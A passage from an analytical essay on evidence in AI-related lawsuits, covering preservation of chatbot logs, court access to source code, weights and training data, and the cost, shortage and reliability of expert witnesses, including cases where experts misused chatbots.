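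The dividing date was probably chosen deliberately, because the music publishers filed their second suit on January 28, according to Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2026). Splitting the records there would let an expert compare Claude's behaviour before and after the suit. The later half covers eight weeks, but the earlier half may cover a much longer period, so simply averaging their rates could give those eight weeks too much influence. To calculate an overall rate, the expert has to weight each half by the total number of prompts Claude received in that period, so Anthropic needs to preserve those totals too.

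The records selected by search term are the best place to look for examples of copied lyrics, but the expert has to leave those records out of any estimated rate.

### Keeping everything or keeping a sample

The cost of storage is a weak argument against preservation. If a typical record takes up 10 kilobytes, a generous estimate for text, 500 million records take up five terabytes. Handling the data costs more. In a December brief, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses old conversations and moves them offline, where it can search little more than details such as the date. To find every chat that mentions the *Times*, it would have to decompress billions of them. A developer that learns the search terms early can apply them to new conversations before compressing them, which gives claimants another reason to ask promptly.

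Privacy is the stronger objection. Most of the people who wrote the chats have no part in the lawsuit, and many deleted their chats expecting them to disappear. Preserving the logs under a court order exposes much less than handing them to the other side, but a hacker could still steal them, and the police or another litigant could demand them. OpenAI also points out in its brief that removing names doesn't make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private.

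A random sample can measure how often a system does something nearly as well as a complete set of logs. In the earlier example, 0.003 per cent of the 100 million deleted chats are relevant. Blanket retention would keep 3,000 relevant chats and almost 100 million irrelevant ones. Keeping a random tenth would save about 300 relevant chats, enough for a useful estimate of the rate, and let the other 90 million deletions go ahead. The developer must draw the sample before deleting anything and record how many chats it came from.

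In this example, a sample has a nine in ten chance of missing any particular conversation. A family suing over what a chatbot told their child needs every message from the child's account, and preserving one account costs almost nothing. Search terms can find some other important records to preserve, but they miss lyrics that a user misspelled or requested in translation.

Wang's blanket order was defensible as an emergency measure, since OpenAI could delete the chats later but could not recover them once they were gone. Keeping the order in place for four and a half months is harder to justify. Searching for the publishers' articles in random samples of deleted and retained chats from a few weeks would probably have shown whether the two groups differed enough to matter. Wang had asked for something similar on May 16, three days after she made the order.

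## Ruling on access to code, weights and training data

Once a developer has preserved the evidence, a judge has to decide how much of it the other side may examine. Claimants ask for query access to the system, logs, internal documents, training data, source code and, occasionally, model weights. These help establish different facts, and the item a developer guards most closely may be of little use in proving the claim.

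### What each kind of access can show

Query access lets a tester send inputs to the system and record the outputs. In a hiring case, an expert could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls query access the weakest form of access to a trained model, but argues that an informative audit needs at least this much because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. In litigation, the results may not reflect how the system behaves in practice, although the paper says they are guaranteed to. A tester may reach the model without the system prompt and filters that ordinary users had, and a developer that recognises the tester's account could treat it differently. A court can reduce both risks by making the developer state under oath which version and settings the tester is using.

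Some interfaces also report the probability that the model gives each possible next word. An expert can use these probabilities to calculate the chance that the model would produce a whole verse, which can save a great deal of testing. If the chance is one in ten million, an expert relying on ordinary queries might have to run millions of them to see the verse once.

Logs record what the system did in use, and training data shows what it could have learned from. Internal documents show what the developer knew and what it told its staff, which is why they made up most of what the families in *Lokken* obtained. An AI product's source code shows how it assembles the prompt, filters the answers and ranks the results.

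An expert who has the weights can run the model at any setting without the developer watching, and can examine its internal calculations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made an early case for giving auditors this kind of access. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has abilities that its developer trained it not to display. The paper is about safety audits, which look for the worst a system might do. In a lawsuit, lyrics that appear only after an expert has retrained the model may prove that the model stored them, but not that any user received them.

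### Whether any court has ordered production of weights

No American court appears to have ordered a developer to hand over a neural network's weights. None of the 13 disputes or groups of disputes that Cen and colleagues tabulate includes such an order. The closest case is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in which people with developmental disabilities challenged a formula that Idaho used to set their care budgets. The state had to produce the formula's weights, its constant, the data behind it, and each person's inputs and results. Unlike a language model's weights, each of the formula's weights could be read as the amount a given answer added to or subtracted from a budget. Anyone with the form and a calculator could therefore check the result.

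Claimants may also have had little reason to ask for weights. Logs and training data are more directly relevant to most copyright claims, and some developers, including Meta, publish their models' weights. Developers of closed models have an unusually strong objection to producing the weights, because anyone who copied them could run the product without paying for it. A court that ordered access would probably have to let the expert test the model on a secured machine powerful enough to run it, without copying the weights.

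### *Chubbs* and *Pickett*

The most developed case law on access concerns the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA program introduced earlier. Mark Perlin, who co-founded its developer, Cybergenetics, has testified for prosecutors in many of the cases.

The first of the two main rulings arose from a reopened investigation into the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old in Long Beach, California. One laboratory found that Martell Chubbs matched a DNA profile that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share. Cybergenetics then analysed the evidence with a program called TrueAllele and reported that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer said the DNA was the only evidence against him, and wanted to examine the code to find out why the two figures differed so much. TrueAllele uses faint signals that human analysts usually discard, so the figures could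 differ without the program being wrong. But using more data doesn't show that the program weighs it correctly.

The trial judge ordered disclosure under a protective order and, when prosecutors refused, excluded the TrueAllele results. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*. The appellate judges held that a defendant must make a "particularized showing" that a trade secret is relevant and necessary before a court can order its disclosure, even under a protective order. Chubbs's expert had said that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but had not explained how he would use it. The judges also held that the constitutional right to confront witnesses did not give Chubbs access to privileged material before trial.

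The judges' criticism of the expert was fair, since he could have named particular assumptions to check, such as how the program handled the number of people who had contributed DNA. The defence had received manuals, patents and articles, and the judges thought its lawyer's grasp of TrueAllele's method undercut her need for the code. This reasoning is weaker, because a person can understand a method without knowing whether a programmer implemented it correctly.

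The New Jersey case arose from a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Conventional DNA analysis linked Corey Pickett to a ski mask but couldn't interpret the samples from the guns. The program TrueAllele linked him to a revolver. Prosecutors asked for a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the program, and Pickett asked for its code so his expert could prepare.

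Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect its code. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Pickett*, the company would choose the time and place, supervise the expert and record the visit on video. Cen and colleagues add that the expert could take only handwritten notes and could have no electronic devices or internet access. The expert would also have had to carry $3 million of insurance and accept automatic liability of $1 million for a breach. Adams, the defence's software expert, objected that under these terms he couldn't compile or run the code, or email specialists in biology and statistics about what he found. He did not believe any expert would accept the liability clause.

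In February 2021, New Jersey's Appellate Division found the terms too burdensome to allow a meaningful review and ordered disclosure under a protective order. A defendant must still show a particular need. According to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021), judges must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, whether the court can protect the company's intellectual property, and any other relevant circumstances. The clinic had represented a non-profit that supported Pickett's position.

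The two rulings differ in large part because the judges trusted the existing studies to different degrees. The California court cited peer-reviewed validation as a reason the code was not needed. The New Jersey court looked at who had done the validating. Cybergenetics or law enforcement bodies had conducted 35 of the 36 studies, and Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. The version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was also newer than any version tested in the studies. Studies by crime laboratories still have value, since a laboratory can learn a lot by testing samples whose sources it knows, but tests of an older version can't reveal a mistake introduced later.

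### The reply that testing shows reliability

Perlin responded, "Lawyers read, scientists test," according to Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. Prosecutor Stephanie Davis Elson developed the argument in *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, citing a 2020 paper by specialists in DNA software, some of whom had found errors in STRmix, a rival of TrueAllele. They knew of no documented case of anyone discovering a coding error by reading code. In their experience, a test produced an odd result, and a programmer then found the cause in the code. A commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics had also concluded that examining source code was not useful for establishing facts in court.

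The argument plausibly describes how programmers usually find faults, but it is less convincing as a reason for secrecy, because outsiders have rarely been allowed to read this kind of code and so have had little chance to find faults that way. Elson also disputed the New Jersey court's account of FST, the New York program mentioned earlier, saying that testing had revealed its undocumented step before anyone confirmed it in the code.

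If testing is what matters, the defence needs a working copy of the program. In *Chubbs*, Cybergenetics offered to run a limited set of the defence's data and demonstrate the results, but did not offer a copy, which it licensed for $60,000. The defence learns much less from a developer's test on a few samples than from a test in which its own expert can keep changing the inputs and investigate any strange results.

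Testing also has limits when likelihood ratios are very large. If TrueAllele's ratios are accurate, a person who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1.62 quintillion or more at most once in 1.62 quintillion comparisons. A study of a few million comparisons could expose a badly exaggerated ratio, but no study could run enough comparisons to confirm one that large. Whether such a ratio is justified depends on the program's assumptions and on whether the code applies them correctly.

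### What happened after *Pickett*

The ruling took effect quickly, with the trial court issuing a protective order on March 1, 2021. The following month, the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused the prosecution both permission to appeal and a stay (*State v. Pickett*, 2021). Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code*, the developer's own list of proceedings, contains no later ruling in the case on either the code or whether a jury could hear the DNA results. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021), the decision might have little wider effect, partly because it covered only reliability challenges at a *Frye* hearing.

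Most other courts have refused to compel disclosure of TrueAllele's code. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to it, and courts denied access in 21. Besides *Pickett*, the exceptions were *Ellis*, a federal case, and *Watson*, in Virginia. In all three, the defence could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

Cen and colleagues conclude that the choice of admissibility standard makes little difference. Courts using *Frye* or Georgia's similar standard refused access in 16 of 17 cases, and courts using *Daubert* refused in three of four. If one more *Daubert* court had ordered disclosure, that refusal rate would have fallen from three-quarters to half, so the survey can't rule out a difference. The 21 refusals are also not all separate judgments about the evidence. The *Pickett* court called the earlier rulings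 a "house of cards" because judges had relied on one another and on the same studies. Elson replied that judges in Ohio and Virginia, among others, had ruled after hearing experts from both sides.

Courts have continued to refuse access. New York's highest court upheld one refusal in *The People v. John Wakefield*, in an opinion by Chief Judge DiFiore (2022). The majority thought that cross-examining Perlin protected the defendant's right to confront the evidence, since human analysts set the program's parameters and reviewed its results. A concurring judge countered by quoting Perlin's testimony that "TrueAllele does the work, we don't." Cybergenetics also lists a February 2026 refusal in Georgia.

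These disputes take a lot of court time whichever side wins. In *State v. Caneiro*, a challenge involving STRmix, a New Jersey judge's order denying the defence's motion runs to more than 200 pages in the copy New Jersey Courts published.

### Inspection rooms and the OpenAI sandbox

Companies in civil cases inspect each other's code fairly routinely. In a patent dispute, a subject specialist and the lawyers first identify the relevant function, and a software engineer then reads its code. Judge Mariane Spearman described this practice in her *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* for a 2017 Washington murder case, although she denied the defendant access to TrueAllele's code. Reading only the relevant code largely answers Perlin's objection that reading the whole program would take more than eight years.

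A secure room works if the expert can search the code, run it, print the important passages and discuss them with colleagues who have signed the same order. Penalties for leaks are reasonable, but they should apply only if a judge finds the expert responsible. The terms offered in *Pickett* protected the code, but they restricted the expert so much that the review would have been nearly pointless.

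Training data needs a different arrangement, because a claimant can't read billions of documents and has to search them. Some courts have ordered production outright. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, a California federal court ordered the company in January 2025 to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a dataset used to train GPT-4, as Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports.

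In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search the training data on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which the court called a "sandbox". OpenAI kept control of the data, and the newspapers had to do the technical work on an unfamiliar system.

On November 14, 2024, the newspapers lost everything they had stored on one of the machines, after spending more than 150 hours searching the training data. Cen and colleagues report that the *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the sandbox. The company recovered much of the material but not the folder structure or file names. Without those, the newspapers couldn't reliably tell where in the training data they had found their articles. Whoever was at fault, the newspapers lost work because their only copy was on their opponent's equipment. An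 order for this kind of inspection should require regular backups of the search results and a record of everyone who logs in.

The newspapers had also sent OpenAI nearly 500 million requests to admit or deny specific facts about the use of their articles. OpenAI said answering them would be unreasonable. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would search the data itself, using web addresses and six-word sequences that the newspapers supplied.

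The second method divides each article into overlapping sequences of six words. An 800-word article contains 795 of them. If a copy differs by a single word in the middle, six sequences no longer match, but the other 789 still do. If someone has changed every sixth word, none match. The method therefore finds close copies wherever they appear but misses paraphrases, whereas searching by web address finds only articles taken from the newspapers' own sites. Common phrases can also produce false matches between six-word sequences, so a few shared sequences prove very little.

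OpenAI had the expertise to run the search, but moving it there meant the newspapers had to trust the result. They could easily check it by including articles they had already found in the sandbox and seeing whether OpenAI's search found them. A match would show only that the article was in the training data. To learn whether ChatGPT ever reproduced it, the newspapers needed the logs. On January 5, 2026, the district court upheld orders for 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, the National Law Review reported.

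OpenAI also asked for the prompts and outputs from the *Times*'s internal AI tool. The court refused in September 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025). It found that the records were irrelevant to the main copyright questions and that reviewing tens of thousands of entries for privileged material would in any case cost too much. OpenAI had to produce far more records, 20 million conversations, but those could show whether ChatGPT had copied the newspapers.

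### Who has the data: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. To test that claim, an expert needs to know who applied, how the software scored them and who advanced.

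Workday stores those records on its servers but says they belong to the employers that use its software. When Mobley's lawyers subpoenaed the employers, they referred the lawyers back to Workday. In American federal courts, a party must produce documents within its "possession, custody, or control", so Workday's storage of the records is at least a strong reason to make it produce them. A judge worried about the employers' rights could give them notice and a short time to object.

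Mobley also asked for any data that Workday had used to check the tool for bias. The company replied that it had no evaluation data because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". Cen and colleagues note that the court accepted this, although Workday had stated in its own fact sheet that it had tested the tool statistically for bias. The distinction between an algorithm and a model has no bearing on whether anyone tested the tool. The court would have done better to order a sworn explanation of the testing described in the fact sheet. Workday separately claimed legal privilege over audits that its lawyers had directed, and the court asked for further argument on that claim.

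Workday did agree to produce the data it had used to train a component that recognises skills, along with documents on the tool's inputs and functions. The training data may show how the component learned that two job titles are related, but can't show whether older applicants received lower scores. Sometimes the necessary records don't exist. In a Connecticut tenant-screening case, the company had recorded race only for applicants whom its software matched to a criminal record, so nobody could compare their racial makeup with that of the full pool of applicants.

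### How big is the burden? *Kadrey v. Meta*

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, thirteen authors sued Meta in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. They asked for material on Meta's efforts to stop Llama from reproducing copyrighted text. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson noted in his order that the first version of the request seemed to cover "a staggering amount of data", though the authors said they did not want all of it.

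Hixson ordered Meta to produce the examples it had used to train Llama to handle intellectual property safely, but not the much larger body of raw material from which it had selected them. Cen and colleagues object that he relied on a technical paper in which Meta had called this material "massive compared to the datasets actually used". Meta was explaining why it preferred a smaller, better set of examples, and the paper gave no estimate of what production would cost. The refusal may still have been right, since examples that Meta had discarded could not have affected Llama's behavior. But size is a poor measure of burden, because copying a large file may cost much less than having lawyers read a small one.

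A Michigan case about automated accusations of unemployment fraud shows how the choice of method can increase the burden of producing records. The state agency proposed to open claimants' records screen by screen, print each page and scan the printouts. Its opponents said that one database query could export the same information. The judge wouldn't choose between the methods without hearing from technical staff on both sides, but made clear that the agency could not use its control of the system to insist on the most laborious one.

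Meta's searches also missed important records. Its corporate witness testified that the company had found no evidence of what it had downloaded from LibGen, a library of pirated books. In April 2025, Meta produced a former employee's download logs. The authors learned of an internal database about approvals for acquiring data only because another document contained a link to it. Another store of files, not searched until September 2025, contained evidence of downloads that Meta had said did not happen. In November, the court allowed more discovery on all of this.

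Judge Vince Chhabria had already ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, largely because the authors had not shown that Llama harmed the market for their books. Cen and colleagues suggest that the missing evidence may have affected that result. The download records seem unlikely to have done so, because they show how Meta obtained the books but provide little evidence of whether Llama's output reduced sales. They matter more to the authors' remaining claim, that Meta distributed pirated copies.

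### A proposed test for access

Both *Chubbs* and *Mobley* show the Catch-22 in which claimants need the evidence to justify asking for it. Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test to resolve this problem.

The first step compares the evidence each side has. A request for access fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with all the developer's evidence. Read literally, the second condition would block every claimant who turns out to be wrong, and nobody can know in advance which claimants those are. It makes more sense to ask whether the developer's evidence could settle the question either way.

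At the second step, the court identifies the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the facts behind the claim. It divides the claimant's benefit from that access by the developer's risk, and any larger request must at least match that ratio. Suppose a publisher can make its case by querying the disputed chatbot, but also asks for logs and weights. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

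| Access | Benefit | Risk | Benefit divided by risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries (the baseline) | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | Sets the minimum |
| Logs | 200 | 30 | 6.7 | Passes |
| Weights | 300 | 150 | 2.0 | Fails |

The third step lets the developer offer a substitute if it would do the same job with at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. In one of Cen and colleagues' examples, a developer says its chatbot didn't copy an article but predicted ordinary journalistic language. The publisher could test this by comparing models released before and after the article appeared. If only the later ones can reproduce it, prediction alone is an unlikely explanation. A developer that has retired the older models could offer a search of its training data instead. It could even refuse access and let the jury assume the evidence was unfavourable.

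The court can measure benefit and risk in different units, such as hours of expert work saved and dollars, and still compare the ratios, as long as it measures every request the same way. A developer gains nothing by exaggerating all its risks tenfold, because every ratio falls by the same proportion. Exaggerating only one risk is more effective. If the developer persuades the judge that the logs carry a risk of 41 instead of 30, the ratio for the logs falls to 4.9 and the request fails.

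The benefits are harder to quantify. Cen and colleagues define the benefit as what the claimant would have to spend to recreate the access independently. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so by that definition access to its weights would be very valuable to the publisher, even if the weights added nothing to the publisher's case. Yet Cen and colleagues expect a request for weights to fail. A better measure would be how much the evidence could change the answer to the disputed question, although a judge can only estimate that roughly.

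The test counts only the risk to the developer, but much of the risk in releasing logs falls on the users whose private conversations they contain. Harm to those users affects the result only if a leak would also cost the developer money.

Using a ratio also favours small requests. A request with a benefit of 1,000 and a risk of 210 has a ratio of 4.8 and would fail, although its benefit exceeds its risk by 790, compared with 80 for the baseline. Judges would probably do better to use the three steps as a list of questions than as a calculation. They can also judge the value of evidence by examining a sample. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 discrimination case that Cen and colleagues cite as a model, the court had some backup tapes restored before deciding about the rest, and then made the claimant pay part of the cost.

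### Showing the secret to the judge first

European law offers another solution to this circular problem. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The firm that had assessed her said a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets.

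The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had used her data to reach its result. The firm could not meet this requirement by just giving her a complex formula, but it might do so by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. Eric Loomis never received that kind of information about his COMPAS scores.

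The court also held that national law can't impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. A company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The person asking for access therefore doesn't have to describe a document that only the company has seen. American judges can also examine documents privately before ruling, but they usually aren't required to.

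The ruling covers automated decisions about individuals and their personal data, so it wouldn't help a publisher looking for copied articles. A separate EU law governs disclosure in claims over defective products. Private review also gives the judge more work. A judge who receives a scoring formula, or 170,000 lines of code, without hearing from the other side's expert may not be able to tell which parts matter.

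## Finding experts and checking their work

An order for access is of little use unless an independent expert can examine what the developer hands over. Cen and colleagues point out that expertise also affects whether a party can ask for the right material in discovery and rebut the other side's technical claims, so claimants need an expert early. They say independent experts are increasingly scarce, but give no count.

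### Where the shortage comes from

Many of the people who best understand AI models work for the companies that build them. Anthropic's sampling expert in *Concord*, for example, was Olivia Chen, one of its own data scientists. Using an employee as an expert is not improper, but the music publishers could not have hired her, and a judge has to take her interest in the result into account.

Former employees of a developer have often signed confidentiality agreements, and some still own its shares. Academics may depend on AI companies for research money, computing time or consulting fees. Protective orders usually let a developer object to an expert who works for a competitor. The objection is often reasonable, since the expert cannot forget a rival's design after reading it, but it excludes people with recent experience of similar systems.

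A court would do better to exclude only experts with a current financial interest in a party or its rivals, and to make the others disclose their connections to AI companies so that the judge or jury can take them into account. Excluding everyone who had ever taken an AI company's money might leave very few experts.

The shortage is worst among specialists who can explain why a neural network behaved as it did, but many disputes don't depend on that explanation. The families in *Lokken* mainly need doctors and people who can interpret an insurer's staffing records. A statistician who has never trained a language model can estimate how often one reproduces lyrics.

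### What experts cost

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and deception, charged $600 an hour to prepare testimony defending Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, ArcaMax reported. An engineer named Autenrieth charged the manufacturer 3M $475 an hour for a report on a factory explosion, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). His total was $90,000, or about 189 hours at that rate. Two fees are too few to show what experts usually charge, and neither man was examining a disputed AI model, which might cost more. Even at these rates, 300 hours of work would cost between $142,500 and $180,000.

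Defendants who rely on public money have much less to spend. In federal criminal cases, the Criminal Justice Act limits an expert's fee to a base amount of $2,400, adjusted upward as federal pay rises. That base amount covers five hours at Autenrieth's rate and four at Hancock's. A judge can certify that a case needs more, but the chief judge of the regional appeals court must then approve the excess. A 40-hour review of a DNA program's code at $475 an hour would cost $19,000, so the defence would need that approval for even a modest examination.

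England's legal aid scheme limits the hourly rates it pays for different kinds of expert, but allows more in exceptional cases. A limit on the total fee mainly restricts how much work an expert can do, while a low hourly rate also restricts who will take the job.

### A capacity calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how a shortage of experts limits the courts. Suppose 1,000 disputes a year each need 300 hours of expert work, and 100 suitable experts each offer 200 hours a year alongside their ordinary jobs. The disputes need 300,000 hours but the experts supply 20,000, which fully covers about 67 disputes and leaves no time for the other 933. If the experts instead divided their time evenly, each dispute would get 20 hours, which might be enough to criticise a developer's report but hardly enough to test a model.

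| Change to the starting assumptions | Disputes that get full service |
|---|---|
| None | 67 |
| Twice as many experts | 133 |
| Each expert offers 300 hours instead of 200 | 100 |
| Conflicts of interest rule out 40 experts | 40 |
| Each side needs its own expert for 300 hours | 33 |
| Each dispute needs 30 hours instead of 300 | 667 |

Doubling the number of experts, doubling their hours or halving the work per dispute would each double the number of disputes experts can handle, but the work per dispute can realistically change the most. Recruiting and training hundreds of experts would take years, and people with full-time jobs can't offer many times 200 hours. A court can sometimes cut the work tenfold by narrowing the question, for instance from why a chatbot produced a verse to whether a screenshot matches the log. AI tools that review code may reduce the work further.

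The calculation overstates how well experts would meet the need, because it ignores who pays. Experts tend to work for whoever can afford them, so the 67 disputes that get full service would not necessarily be the 67 that most need it. A developer could also hire several leading experts for minor tasks, creating conflicts of interest that prevent them from working for anyone suing it.

### How a judge can test an expert

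Judges can consult Baker and Hobart's AI guide in the newest edition of the federal *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which came out at the end of 2025, according to Schachtman Law's *A New Year, A New Reference Manual*. An earlier primer, *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*, covers Rule 702, *Daubert* and *Frye*, and has a section on probing a system for bias.

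A judge can start by asking whether the expert's experience fits the question. Someone who has built image-recognition software may know little about sampling chatbot logs. But a qualified expert can still do poor work. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino threw out Hancock's testimony, which he had drafted with a chatbot's help, because it cited articles that didn't exist. ArcaMax reported that she did not dispute his expertise.

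A judge can also ask whether another expert could repeat the work. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a family trust, a financial expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, but couldn't remember what he had typed. The New York judge put one investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers. Although they differed by well under 1 per cent, the test showed why the missing prompt mattered, and it needed no technical training. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) explains that the court held that lawyers must disclose such use of AI and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing.

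An expert's software can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose it finds 95 per cent of copied lyrics and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other answers. If 100 of a million chatbot answers contain copied lyrics, the software will flag 95 of those and about 1,000 others. More than 90 per cent of the flagged answers are then mistakes, even though the expert can truthfully say the software is 99.9 per cent accurate on answers without copied lyrics. A judge should therefore ask what share of the flagged answers were wrong and who checked them.

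Cross-examination works well for exposing carelessness and bias if the opposing lawyer knows what to ask. It is less useful for choosing between two careful experts who disagree, and a party without its own expert may not recognise the weak points in a report.

English courts can order the experts to meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. This can reduce two long reports to a few disagreements that a judge can follow. A judge may also question the experts together, a practice that began in Australia and that lawyers call "hot-tubbing". Each expert can respond immediately to the other's answers, though this may give the more fluent speaker an unfair advantage. The experts may also agree on something false if they both relied on the developer's description of its system.

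At a hearing in *Concord* in May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen questioned both sides' experts, who had proposed very different margins of error for a sample of Claude's records. Their answers revealed a range that both considered valid, and she chose a figure within it. If experts still disagree widely, a judge can appoint a neutral one.

### The invented citation in *Concord v. Anthropic*

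At the same hearing, the publishers told van Keulen that Chen's written declaration cited an article that did not exist and attributed it to authors who had never worked together. They asked her to strike the whole declaration. She gave Anthropic time to investigate.

In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Anthropic's lawyers admitted using Claude, the chatbot in dispute, to format at least three citations. Claude gave the correct link to a real article, found through a Google search, but invented its title and listed the wrong authors. The lawyers said they had checked the citations by hand and missed the error. Judge van Keulen found it hard to see how a person checking the citation could have missed a completely different title.

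The judge struck one paragraph of Chen's declaration and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole document. That seems proportionate, because a real article existed and Chen could explain her reasoning when the judge questioned her. But the mistake showed that nobody had checked the declaration properly, which is a reason to look more closely at the parts that are harder to verify.

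Other courts have considered how much an expert's work depended on AI. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight*, a judge refused to exclude an expert who had used a chatbot to double-check his work, Greenberg Traurig reports. In another federal case, an expert named Sawyer had not verified the sources in his report, some of which AI had invented. The court found his scientific method otherwise reliable and left the problem for cross-examination at trial, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The defendant appealed the decision within the court, but won the case on other grounds before the judge ruled on the appeal.

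### ChatGPT and the 3M explosion trial

In January 2020, a hose leaked flammable gas at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, and the resulting explosion killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. Survivors and neighbours sued 3M, alleging that it had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly. 3M hired Autenrieth to write an independent report on the accident.

A lawyer for the plaintiffs noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. According to Plagiarism Today, Autenrieth's deposition (questioning under oath before trial) stopped for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT records, which filled 350 pages. 404 Media reported that he had asked ChatGPT for an "exceptional expert witness report" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault" (Koebler, 2026). He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked,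 "what am I looking at?"

3M tried to disqualify its own expert, but the plaintiffs called him to testify. He admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of his report but still defended his credentials, according to Irish Legal News' *Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*. The plaintiffs said ChatGPT had produced more than 80 per cent of it, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

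The share of a report that AI wrote matters less than the instructions the expert gave it. An expert could use AI to turn his own findings into clear prose and still give an honest opinion. Autenrieth's prompt specified the conclusion, and his question about the pictures suggests that he didn't recognise some of the equipment. Experts could write reports to order long before ChatGPT, but they rarely left such a clear record of it.

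In August 2026, the jury found 3M 30 per cent responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to an announcement by their lawyers, Arnold & Itkin, *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026). The plaintiffs might well have won without the ChatGPT records, since Plagiarism Today notes that 3M is also appealing two similar decisions that found it partly responsible.

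Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah medical billing case in which an expert's reliance on ChatGPT also came to light only at his deposition. In both cases, the other side exposed the report's problems through questioning, and in *Concord* the publishers looked up the citation. None of these discoveries required knowledge of AI, but they did require a well-prepared opponent, so an expert's problems are more likely to go unnoticed when the other side is underfunded.

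### The missing prompts in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*

The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert is Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science. Shell had produced many documents, and Oreskes and her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select those that might be relevant. Oreskes testified that she used AI "as a sieve". In her May 2025 report, she had disclosed the use of AI and certain search terms, but not the prompts.

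Shell asked for the prompts. CLF replied that no experimental prompts had survived, that its expert had used "search terms", not prompts, and that the parties had agreed to keep experts' notes, drafts and communications private. On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any prompts or queries used for the report. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first such order from a federal court. Farrish reasoned that the way Oreskes narrowed down the documents was part of her method, and that the parties' agreement did not clearly cover prompts. He also had reason to suspect that more existed, because Kaurov had used the word "prompts" in a sworn statement.

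Dechert explains that CLF could comply by swearing it had no such material, but risked sanctions if that proved untrue. CLF asked District Judge Vernon Oliver to overturn the order, arguing that Farrish had applied too broad a standard and that Shell had never made a formal request. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reported that CLF also argued it would have to disclose something that didn't exist. In June, Oliver suspended the order while he considered the objections.

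Oliver rejected every objection in November 2026 and, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), gave a second reason for disclosure. Federal Civil Rule 26 requires an expert's report to include the basis for each opinion, and he held that the prompts used to choose which documents Oreskes read were part of that basis. Under this reasoning, an expert should disclose such prompts with the report, without waiting for the other side to ask. CLF has until December 18, 2026, to comply, although nobody kept a complete record of the prompts.

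The ruling is right about what matters, because Oreskes could have read every selected document fairly and still reached a distorted conclusion if the model had filtered out documents that favoured Shell. Mayer Brown warns that experts may now face demands for every draft prompt and abandoned query, which could become expensive. But an expert can save prompts automatically at almost no cost, and a court can limit disclosure to the prompts that affected the final selection.

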